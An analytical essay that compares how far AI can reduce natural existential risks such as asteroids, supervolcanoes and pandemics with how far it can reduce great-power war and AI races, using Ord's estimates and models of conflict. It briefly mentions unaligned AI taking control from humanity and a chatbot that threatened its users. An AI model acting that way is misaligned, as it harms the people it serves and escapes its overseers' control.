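# Great-power war and AI arms races as existential risks: can AI help as much as it can with natural hazards?

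## Natural and human-caused risks to humanity's future

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified dangers by how many people they affect and how severely, and reserved the word "existential" for those that are both global and terminal. Extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a tyranny that never ends also qualifies.

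Under the definition of existential risk, a war's death toll matters only so far as it affects whether humanity can recover. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, some 3 per cent of everyone then alive, yet the loss is hard to find on a graph of world population. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as "endurable", along with a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*, the Oxford philosopher imagined a Reich that lasted a million years instead. He said people might still call that an irrevocable disaster, though he doubted that the Nazis had the technology to achieve it.

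The Second World War also produced the atomic bomb. Before the first test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom counts that test as the first human-made existential risk. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but nobody could be sure of that then, and people have to act on what they know. The American and Soviet arsenals that followed were a much greater danger, because humanity might not survive a war fought with them.

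### Nature, people and rivalry

A natural hazard is a threat whose source is not human action, such as an asteroid, a supervolcano or a naturally arising pandemic. A human-caused risk comes from the actions of people, firms or states, whether deliberate or accidental. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), Ord declined to class even naturally arising pandemics as natural, because human activity may make outbreaks more likely and a connected world spreads them further. They count as natural hazards here because the disease has a natural source, even if human activity helps it spread.

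Ord distinguishes natural from human-caused risks because humanity has a long record of surviving natural ones. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be about two in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk must be below roughly 1 in 2,000 per century. One objection is that only survivors can make this calculation, and Ord concedes that some theories of how to reason about one's own existence would pose problems for his argument. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century, so there is no comparable record for them. We therefore lack a strong reason to think human-caused risks are low, though, as Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, this does not prove that they are high.

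Many of the human-caused risks arise from rivalry between great powers, which are states with global interests and the military strength to defend them against rivals. There is no agreed list of great powers, but any list would include the United States and China. Most would also include Russia because of its nuclear arsenal, and India may be added as its economy grows.

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up military capability largely in response to one another. It is often driven by the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to feel safer make its rival feel less safe. Suppose a state builds missile defences because it fears an attack. Its rival now doubts that its own missiles would get through, so it builds more of them. The first state takes the new missiles as proof that it was right to worry and extends its defences. Both governments have spent money and become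 less secure, though neither wanted a war. Bostrom describes a more severe condition, arms race instability, in which escalating is each side's best move whatever the other side does. Foresight alone does not solve this problem. Bostrom points out that the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

An AI race is a competition to build or deploy more capable AI first, whether or not its main purpose is military. *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk Ord gave in February 2024, describes a commercial one. OpenAI and DeepMind were already racing, and Anthropic had joined them, when Microsoft used its investment in OpenAI to compete with Google in search in 2023. The chatbot Microsoft released produced threats against some of its users. Google responded by merging its two AI laboratories and putting language models into products faster.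 Each company was reacting to the other, and Ord worries that companies in that position cut corners on safety and find it harder to stop.

Great-power rivalry can also do damage without any fighting. An existential risk factor is something that raises other existential risks, even if it would rarely cause a catastrophe by itself. Ord measures a factor by asking how far total existential risk would fall if it were removed from the coming century. He told Wiblin and colleagues that removing war between great powers would lower the total by something like a tenth, since states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total at 1 in 6, so the reduction would be 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. The contributions of different factors shouldn't be added together, because they overlap and removing one leaves less risk for the next to remove.

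### State risks and step risks

Risks also differ in timing. A state risk accumulates for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts. For example, each year without a defence against large asteroids adds another year's chance of an impact. A step risk arises once, during a transition. The usual example is the creation of the first superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Afterwards, either the catastrophe has happened or the danger has largely passed.

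This division does not match the one between natural and human-caused risks. A standing nuclear confrontation is entirely human-made, but its danger builds up year by year, as the danger from asteroids does. An AI race mostly affects a step, because it shortens the time anyone has to prepare.

### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave his own estimates of the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. "Unaligned AI" roughly means AI that pursues goals at odds with human values.

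| Source of risk | Ord's 2020 estimate, next hundred years | Compared with all natural risks |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | one hundredth |
| All natural risks (without pandemics) | 1 in 10,000 | equal |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 330 times |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1,000 times |

Ord's estimates are judgements. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had kept the table separate from the science in the book, and that he did not expect the evidence to compel readers to accept his numbers. He got the AI figure by multiplying two guesses, a 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20 per cent chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

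In the book, Ord allows that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), found that margin surprisingly narrow. A commenter replied that a factor of three is about what one gets from rounding to the nearest power of ten, so Ord is in effect claiming only that his orders of magnitude are right. Even that claim may be too confident. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the practice of making up a number for the probability of doom, after a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent. His criticism weakens each estimate in the table more than it weakens the comparison between them, since Ord's figure for unaligned AI would have to be wrong by a factor of a thousand, relative to his figure for natural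 hazards, for the two risks to be equal.

Ord's total of 1 in 6 already allows for humanity's efforts to protect itself, so it may include some future help from AI. He would put the total at about 1 in 3 if those efforts did not increase. The total also includes collapses from which survivors never recover, whereas a minister's speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) gives 1 in 6 as the odds of human extinction. The table has no row for great-power war as a risk factor or for an AI race. Other rows include their effects, but it is unclear to what extent. MichaelA could not tell whether "unaligned AI" covers a system that faithfully serves a power-hungry operator, or one that destabilizes nuclear strategy as a by-product of its ordinary work.

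Ord has since said which way some of his estimates have moved, but he has not replaced the figures. In the 2024 talk he said that none had moved far, given how coarsely he had rounded them. He judged the risk from climate change to be lower. He judged the risk from nuclear war to be higher, citing the invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace. He saw many changes on pandemics and AI, but no clear direction. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, meaning systems that could take over the world if they were so inclined and were already doubling the pace of science.

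### What "harder" means

A government can change its plans when it learns of a rival's new defence, whereas an asteroid keeps to its orbit after astronomers find it. This difference is the basis for the claim that AI will help far less with war and arms races than with natural hazards. The question is whether a given amount of AI assistance, meaning the use of AI to reduce a risk, removes a smaller share of human-caused risk than of natural risk. Reducing a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 removes half of it, as does reducing one from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, although the second reduction is a hundred times larger in absolute terms. Tractability is how much of a problem a given increase in effort would solve.

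One risk can be "harder" for AI to reduce than another in the sense that the same assistance removes a smaller share of it. For example, software that spots preparations for an attack in satellite images becomes less useful once the other side learns to hide them.

One risk can also be harder to reduce than another because governments must give up more to do it. A treaty that both sides can verify might cut the danger of war by as large a share as a telescope survey cuts the danger from asteroids, but the treaty would require governments to give up weapons or secrecy. Comparing the two only by the share of risk removed would miss this difference.

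Attempts to help may also increase the risk. Ord's 2024 talk gives two contrasting examples from biology. Better air filtration works against almost any airborne germ and doesn't help an attacker. Language models that explain biology well may speed up useful research, but they also increase the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen. The share of risk removed can therefore be negative, which is hardly possible for a telescope that looks for asteroids.

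Ord also distinguishes lowering a risk from discovering that it was lower than people thought. Cuts in emissions made extreme climate change less likely, whereas a narrower estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide only showed that the worst cases had been less likely than people feared. AI could help in both ways, but discoveries about a rival state may not stay true, because its intentions can change with a new leader.

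### Which AI

How much AI can help depends heavily on whether "AI" means present tools or something much stronger. Present tools speed up particular jobs, but people still decide what to do with the results. For example, when Ord wrote his book, biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins, and DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of 200 million.

An aligned superintelligence is one that reliably acts on the intentions or values it is supposed to serve. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that such a system could reduce or eliminate natural risks by devising protective technologies or by settling space, so that civilisation would outlast a disaster on Earth. The paper also predicts that it would improve humanity's chances with other dangerous technologies, and at one point calls it powerful enough to eliminate all further risks.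 That last claim is almost true by the definition of superintelligence, and it doesn't address whose intentions the system serves. A superintelligence that obeys one great power and frightens another is aligned in a sense, but it may not bring peace.

Other writers expect less from AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that aligned superintelligence could solve some, but not all, of the challenges that rapid AI progress will bring. Ord suggested to Wiblin that a system that became brilliant inside a data centre might at first resemble an exceptional new graduate, without the experience, relationships and trust that senior jobs require. He was talking about running a large company, but diplomacy also depends on these things, probably even more, whereas asteroid detection hardly depends on them.

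Someone must take the step risk of building such a system before it can help. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares this risk with the risk of waiting, based on guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe and that each further year of alignment research lowers the risk by about 1 percentage point. On Ord's figures, a year's delay adds only 0.0001 of a percentage point of natural risk, so asteroids and volcanoes would be a reason to hurry only if the guess about research were more than ten thousand times too high. Including nuclear war, climate change and the other state risks raises the risk added by each year of waiting to about 0.003 of a percentage point, still some 300 times smaller than the reduction from research.

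The case for speed improves only when the author includes other step risks, mainly engineered pandemics, which total about 8 per cent over the century. The calculation still counts nuclear war only as a direct cause of catastrophe. The paper discusses war's indirect effects separately, without quantifying them. In its account, worse relations between great powers would make it harder to coordinate on AI and would push states to compete over it.

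## How AI can reduce the danger from asteroids, volcanoes and natural pandemics

To protect themselves against a natural hazard, people have to detect it, predict what it will do, prevent it if they can and otherwise survive it. Today's AI tools help most where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, and much less where nobody has paid for equipment such as telescopes or where governments won't share what they know.

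### How much natural risk there is to remove

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) makes Ord's argument from humanity's long survival more exact, and so limits how much any defence against natural hazards could reduce the risk of extinction. It assumes that natural causes have threatened our species at a constant yearly rate, μ, so the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed would be about one in a million, so the paper rules out rates that high. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, which makes higher rates doubtful but not impossible. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

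Over a century, these three limits come to about 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. They are based on how unlikely our survival would be at a given rate, which is not the probability that the rate is correct.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also test how far survivorship bias, the problem that only survivors can make this calculation, could distort the limits. They add a second random event to the model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past. If extinction rates were high and this moment usually came late, the few species that reached it would mostly have done so unusually fast, and they would look back on a short history. Because our history is long, the bias loosens the limits by less than a factor of two in the simplest model, however slowly observers tend to emerge. The argument fails if observers need a nearly fixed 200,000 years to emerge, with almost no chance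 of arriving early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread.

The calculation has two larger gaps. It covers only extinction, and hunter-gatherers had no industrial civilisation to lose, so their survival is weak evidence about whether ours could recover from a collapse. It also covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk, which leaves out, for example, the chance that a government mistakes a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.

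Even so, natural hazards pose little extinction risk. If AI eliminated all of it, extinction risk per century would fall by at most about 0.1 percentage points using the 1-in-870 limit, and by about 0.01 points using Ord's estimate.

### Asteroids

Astronomers have found most of the asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (Hadjara, Pomazan and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at about 95 per cent for near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 kilometre. *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024), based on an asteroid-warning survey, puts it at 88 per cent. The figures differ because astronomers have to infer the total number of asteroids from what their telescopes find and miss, and the ATLAS study infers a larger total.

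The catalogue is much less complete for objects less than 1 kilometre wide. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45 per cent, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* estimates that the search would take another 30 years at its existing pace.

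The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should speed up the discovery of near-Earth objects. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) simulated the observatory's ten-year survey and found that it would discover about 127,000 of them.

| Diameter | Share already found | Share Rubin should find in ten years | Average time between impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 km | 88 to 95% | 91% | about 500,000 years |
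| Above 140 m | 36 to 55%, depending on the estimate | 72% | about 11,000 years |
| 45 to 140 m | about 10% | no figure | decades to centuries, for everything below 140 m |

Astronomers rely on software for much of the work of finding asteroids. A survey camera records millions of points of light, and a program picks out the few that move and links their positions into orbits. Fast asteroids leave streaks, which people have traditionally checked by eye. *Deep learning to improve the discovery of near-Earth asteroids* (2025) describes a neural network trained to find these streaks in images from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey in California. The network found 84 per cent of the streaks, and 82 per cent of its detections were real. Training on simulated streaks worked almost as well as training on real ones, which is useful because real examples are scarce.

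*Machine Learning Assisted NEO Discovery and Polarimetric Characterisation with Astronomical Surveys* (2026) reports a larger gain for the European space telescope Euclid. On simulated images, a neural network detected 50 per cent more asteroids than a traditional program because it could pick up fainter and slower ones. However, the paper estimates that only 44 per cent of the candidates from a blind machine-learning search were real, and false candidates can waste telescope time.

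AI deserves only part of the credit for Rubin's impressive early results. The University of Washington (2026) reported more than 11,000 new asteroids, including 33 near-Earth objects, from about six weeks of observations. It credits a large mirror, a huge camera and new algorithms, and not all of the algorithms are AI. The full survey began in June 2026 (Department of Energy, *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie*, 2026). In November the telescope closed for eleven nights while engineers repaired the camera's cooling system (Rubin Observatory, *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)*, 2026).

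Checking discoveries is another bottleneck that better software could ease. Outside astronomers who find objects in Rubin's data must get the observatory's approval before the Minor Planet Center, the world's clearing house for asteroid observations, will consider their findings. In Rubin Observatory's *Guidance for submitting Rubin (X05) Solar System discoveries to the MPC* (2026), the astronomer Mario Jurić asks people to hold back the candidates that are hardest to get right. His team is building an automated system and hopes to cut the time between discovery and submission to minutes or seconds.

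Software can't find an asteroid in a part of the sky that telescopes can't observe. Telescopes on the ground can't look close to the Sun, so asteroids approaching from that direction may go unnoticed until days before they reach Earth. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2019 OK, between 60 and 130 metres wide, on the day it passed inside the Moon's orbit. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) tested the new observatory against simulated asteroids on course for Earth and found that it would discover about 80 per cent of those above 140 metres before impact, but only 13.7 per cent overall, because most impactors are small.

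NASA's planned infrared space telescope would fill part of this gap. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives its launch date as no earlier than September 2027. The main obstacle has been money. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that funding constraints delayed the project and raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. In May 2025 the office that runs American planetary defence had one full-time civil servant. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Congress had rejected most of a proposed 25 per cent cut to NASA's budget. A better neural network would have made little difference to these funding and staffing problems.

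Prediction is the strongest part of asteroid defence, because the physics of orbits is well understood. Astronomers found the asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres wide, in December 2024. By February 2025 the estimated chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 had risen to about 3 per cent, and within days it fell almost to zero. Early observations allow a wide range of future positions, and Earth takes up a small part of that range. As new observations narrow the range, Earth takes up a larger share, so the probability rises, then falls once the range no longer includes Earth. Only more observations could settle whether the asteroid would hit, although software can help by finding an asteroid in old images that nobody had searched for it.

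Predicting how often unknown asteroids will strike is harder. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) followed five million simulated objects for 150 years and counted three impacts. At that rate, the estimated 22,800 real objects larger than 140 metres would produce one impact about every 11,000 years. One more or one fewer simulated impact would have changed the estimated rate by a third.

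Asteroid deflection has worked in one real test. In September 2022 NASA crashed the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a body about 150 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid. Nugent and colleagues report a measured speed change of 2.6 millimetres per second, which altered Dimorphos's orbital period by 33 minutes. A push that small must come years before the expected impact. It moves an object about 80 kilometres a year, or roughly three times as far if the push is along the object's direction of travel around the Sun. At the faster rate, an asteroid of the same size aimed at the centre of the Earth would need about 26 years to move by the Earth's radius. A bigger spacecraft or several of them would reduce the time needed. The remaining obstacles are engineering, money and agreement about who should launch, since a failed deflection could move the point of impact from one country to another.

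If prevention failed, people could evacuate a town before a small asteroid hit. A large impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky, and survival would depend on having enough food, as it would after a giant eruption.

### Supervolcanoes

A supervolcano can eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material in a single eruption. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite one estimate of about 1.1 million years between such eruptions and a more recent one of 17,000 years. Extinction must be much rarer than the eruptions. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after it. Climate records from the region show no severe volcanic winter, but they average over decades, so they could miss a short, severe one.

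Volcanologists watch for small earthquakes, escaping gas and swelling ground, which satellite radar can measure. Machine learning is well suited to detecting faint earthquakes in noisy data and to scanning radar images of far more volcanoes than people could check by hand. But many dangerous volcanoes have few or no instruments on the ground, for lack of money.

Limited knowledge of supereruptions makes them hard for AI to forecast. Monitoring works well enough to save lives in ordinary eruptions. Iceland, for example, evacuated the town of Grindavík in November 2023, about five weeks before lava broke out nearby. But nobody has recorded the build-up to a supereruption with modern instruments, so a model has no examples to learn from. Signs of unrest can also be hard to interpret. Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic crater near Naples, has not erupted since 1538, despite several periods of unrest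 since the 1950s. An algorithm trained on smaller volcanoes might learn which signs precede an eruption but not which ones indicate that it will be enormous.

Nobody has a tested way to prevent a volcanic eruption. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory once proposed cooling Yellowstone by pumping water through the hot rock around its magma, which would take thousands of years. The magma lies kilometres down and holds a vast amount of heat, and drilling in the wrong place might set off an eruption. Engineers also have no harmless target on which to test a method and measure the result, as they did in the DART asteroid mission. A superintelligence might find a better method, but it would still have to prove that the method was safe.

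The remaining problem is survival, which depends mainly on food. Sulphur from a large eruption forms a haze that dims sunlight and can ruin harvests for years. Crops failed in Europe and North America the summer after Tambora erupted in 1815, and that eruption was much smaller than a supereruption. The world's cereal stocks would last roughly four months at normal consumption. People could stretch them by eating grain that now goes to animals. Researchers have also proposed foods that need little or no sunlight, such as seaweed, sugar made from wood and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

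AI could help to design these processes and plan rations, but factories take time to build, so any that had only been designed would produce no food in the first winter. Trade may be a greater weakness. When rice prices rose in 2007 and 2008, India and Vietnam restricted exports to protect their own consumers. If exporters did the same after a disaster, people in importing countries could starve even if the world had enough food in total.

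### Natural pandemics

Humanity's survival record is less reassuring about disease than about asteroids or volcanoes, because modern life has changed the risk from disease. The record is still informative, though. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the yearly extinction risk from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied it by at least 14, and perhaps by 870. Medicine and sanitation, however, lower the risk.

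On 31 December 2019 BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans news reports and airline data, warned its clients about the outbreak in Wuhan that became the COVID-19 pandemic. Most governments took no serious action for weeks. Earlier detection would have been valuable, since the virus was already spreading, but a warning achieves little if officials ignore it or the affected country conceals its cases. In his preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the astronomer Martin Rees argues that the world would have coped far better with more international planning and preparation.

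Software can spot an unfamiliar virus in sewage or hospital samples, but its performance depends on the samples it gets, so the main limit is cooperation between governments. Progress on that has been uneven. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but left the rules for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens, and the vaccines developed from them, to further negotiation. The United States left the organisation in January 2026.

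AI did little for diagnosis during COVID-19. Research groups published hundreds of models for recognising the disease in chest scans, but reviewers judged almost none of them fit for clinical use, largely because the training data were poor. Health services diagnosed the disease with laboratory tests instead, once factories could make enough of them. Better data would fix part of this problem, but hardly any exist in the first weeks of a new disease.

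Vaccine design was already fast in 2020. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine that January, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. Regulators first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December. Trials and manufacturing took most of those eleven months. If AI had reduced Moderna's design time to zero, its vaccine would have arrived a few days sooner.

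AI matters more for vaccines that biologists don't yet know how to make, such as one that protects against a whole family of viruses. AI is getting better at biological design. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics, but the ability to design viral genomes could also be used to cause harm.

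Funding cuts can undo these gains. In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services began cancelling 22 projects, worth almost $500 million in total, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna had designed so quickly. Until a vaccine arrives, people depend on masks, clean air and essential workers who keep food and power flowing. Meeting these needs mostly takes stockpiling and engineering.

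### Could asteroid defence be more dangerous than asteroids?

Asteroids are the hazard that people understand best and are closest to being able to prevent, but the technology to deflect them could create a new danger. Sagan and Ostro (1994) pointed out in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that anyone able to push an asteroid off a collision course could also push a harmless one onto one. They thought the second task was harder, but not by orders of magnitude.

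Sagan and Ostro argued that the danger of someone diverting an asteroid into the Earth grows as astronomers find more asteroids. In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 near-Earth asteroids at least 1 kilometre wide, and Sagan and Ostro estimated that only about one a century would pass close enough to be diverted. Diverting one of the best candidates, 1991 OA, would take nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons before its approach in 2070. They warned that once nearly all the large asteroids were mapped, an attacker might find a suitable one within a few years. Astronomers have now found about 900. By the same proportion, one usable asteroid would pass roughly every eleven years.

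The searches that produced this list have also lowered the estimated natural risk. An asteroid wider than 1 kilometre hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, which is a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. None of the known ones has a meaningful chance of hitting, so the remaining risk comes from the 5 to 12 per cent that are undiscovered. Excluding comets, that risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 40,000 per century. Deflection technology would be the smaller danger only if the chance of it being used to divert an asteroid towards the Earth, deliberately or by accident, were lower than that.

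*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (SSSB means "small solar system body"), an analysis from the charity Founders Pledge, argues that the danger of someone using an asteroid as a weapon is much smaller than Sagan suggested. A defender only has to make the asteroid miss the Earth, while an attacker has to hit one small target and keep the asteroid on course after the defender pushes back. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, concluded that an attacker would wait months for a result, by which time the political dispute might have changed completely. A nuclear state already has faster weapons, and someone who wanted to kill everyone would find biological weapons cheaper.

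These are good reasons to doubt that a government would choose such a weapon, but they don't establish that the chance is below 1 in 100,000. Sagan and Ostro were thinking of a future Hitler, a religious fanatic or incompetent technicians, none of whom need a sensible military objective. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but says it may still be the bigger risk.

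Existing technology matters more than either argument. A kilometre-wide asteroid has about 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, so a spacecraft like DART would barely move it, and nobody has the heavy nuclear system that Sagan and Ostro feared. At present, the danger of someone diverting an asteroid towards Earth is therefore probably smaller than even the small danger of a natural impact. If a country kept such a system ready to launch for centuries, diversion could easily become the greater danger.

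Sagan and Ostro proposed searching immediately but building the means of deflection only after finding a threat, since there would probably be decades of warning before a large asteroid hit. That still looks right for large asteroids, and small spacecraft like DART add little danger in the meantime. Waiting doesn't work for comets from the outer solar system, which may be detected only a few months before impact. Sagan and Ostro thought defending against those comets was beyond civilisation's means and would bring risks even harder to accept.

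Better AI would reduce the defender's advantage by making guidance more precise, because hitting the Earth with an asteroid is mainly a problem of accuracy. It would also improve surveys, which would make it harder to move an asteroid in secret, provided that the countries tracking it shared their data.

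## Why an adversary makes AI assistance less effective

The argument that AI will help less with war than with natural hazards has four steps:

1. A rival changes its behaviour in response to defences, and an asteroid does not.
2. Rivals gain access to similar AI.
3. Security is partly relative, so when rivals gain equally, some or all of the gains cancel.
4. The same AI therefore removes a smaller share of human-caused risk than of natural risk.

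The argument holds even if the gains don't cancel completely. If AI halved the danger from volcanoes but cut the danger from war by only a tenth, the conclusion would still be true.

### A simple contest

*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) reviews several formulas that economists use to calculate the chance of winning a conflict from each side's effort. In one of the simplest, the chance that an attack succeeds is A/(A + D), where A is the attacker's effort and D is the defender's. Effort can mean soldiers, money or the work of AI systems.

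Suppose the attacker's effort, A, and the defender's effort, D, are both 10, so an attack has a 50 per cent chance of success. If AI doubles only the defender's effort, the chance falls to 10/30, or 33 per cent. If AI doubles both efforts, the chance is 20/40, or 50 per cent again. Multiplying both efforts by any other number also leaves the chance unchanged, because it depends only on their ratio.

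For a natural hazard, A is a fixed number, so better defences always reduce the chance of harm.

| AI multiplies effort by | Chance of harm from a hazard of fixed strength | Chance that a rival's attack succeeds, if both sides use AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% |

These numbers illustrate the logic and are not estimates of any real danger. The formula gives only the chance that an attack succeeds once launched. It leaves out how likely an attack is and the risk that a failed attack still starts a catastrophic war.

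### How a rival responds

*Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models a government that divides its spending between protection from terrorists and from natural disasters. The chance of damage from a disaster depends only on what the government spends, but for an attack it also depends on the attacker, who can see the defences before deciding how much effort to make.

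Stronger defences can make an attacker try harder or give up. In one of the paper's cases, the attacker values success at 500 units of effort. If the government spends nothing, the attacker spends about 6 units and has an 8.6 per cent chance of causing damage. If the government spends 11.5 units, the attacker roughly doubles its effort and the chance falls to 5 per cent. It would have fallen to 3.3 per cent if the attacker had not responded, so the attacker's extra effort cancels about a third of the benefit.

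At 49 units of defence, however, attacking is no longer worthwhile, so the attacker spends nothing. In the same model, no finite amount of spending eliminates the risk from a natural disaster. An adversary's ability to respond can therefore make defence more effective, if the defence is strong enough to deter an attack. Governments can also inform, deceive or distract terrorists, as GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* points out, but not a hurricane. Zhuang and Bier find that a government should generally advertise its defences instead of hiding them, for the same reason.

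Deterring an attacker by defence alone is harder when there are many targets, because an attacker who gives up on one can turn to another. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) analyses how a government should divide a limited budget between sites. The government should concentrate on the sites where its money has the most effect when the threat is a chance event, but spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an adversary. An astronomer who uses AI to find the easiest undiscovered asteroids first clearly gains from each one found, but a network defender who uses it to fix the easiest flaws first may gain very little if an intruder needs only one of the others.

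Both papers are about terrorism. A great power has far more resources than a terrorist group, so it would cost much more to make its attacks unprofitable through defence alone. But a great power has cities and an economy to lose, which makes it easier to deter with the threat of retaliation.

### What if only one side has the AI?

A long lead in AI would certainly help the country that held it, but it would not necessarily make the world safer. The possibility of such a lead makes the second step of the argument look like the easiest to deny.

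Suppose two states each have a strength of 10, which they can use for attack or defence, and AI doubles the strength of one of them. The chance that its rival could attack it successfully falls from 50 to 33 per cent, but the chance that it could attack its rival successfully rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The average is still 50 per cent, so on this formula a lead in AI only moves the danger from one state to the other.

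The result is different for AI that helps only with defence. If both states double their defences and neither improves its attack, each becomes safer, and the state with better AI has good reason to share it. So whether rivals can use AI to attack matters more than whether they have equal access to it. But many uses of AI help with both attack and defence. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both the people who repair the flaws and those who exploit them.

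### Do equal gains cancel?

The exact cancelling in the table results from the formula. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that in formulas based on ratios, a side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent that spends anything at all. Such a formula rules out lasting peace between two unarmed states by assumption, because the first to buy a single gun would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 100 per cent.

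Hirshleifer's alternative depends on the difference between the defender's effort, D, and the attacker's, A. The attacker's chance is 1/(1 + e^(k(D − A))), where k measures how much a given difference matters. With k at 0.04, an attacker with 100 units has a 31 per cent chance against a defender with 120. If AI doubles both efforts, the gap grows from 20 units to 40 and the chance falls to 17 per cent. The ratio formula would give 45 per cent in both cases. If the outcome depends on the difference in effort, equal percentage growth helps whichever side was already ahead, whether defender or attacker.

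The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Most writers treat it as a fixed feature of an era's technology. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how it changes when both sides invest more. This is a good way to think about AI that lets soldiers and hackers do more of what they already do.

One example is the search for "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system contains 100 flaws and each side finds some of them at random.

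| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so more searching helps the attacker. With enough searching, the defender finds nearly all of them and the attacker has little left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a similar pattern in ground invasions. A small defending army has to leave gaps in its line, where an attacker can concentrate its forces, while a large enough army can cover the whole front. In 1940 the German army took advantage of France not having extended the Maginot Line fortifications along the Belgian border.

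This is the best reason to think that better AI could eventually favour defence even if everyone has it. The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that a flaw becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it, but companies can take months to install repairs. However, if automated tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender benefits sooner.

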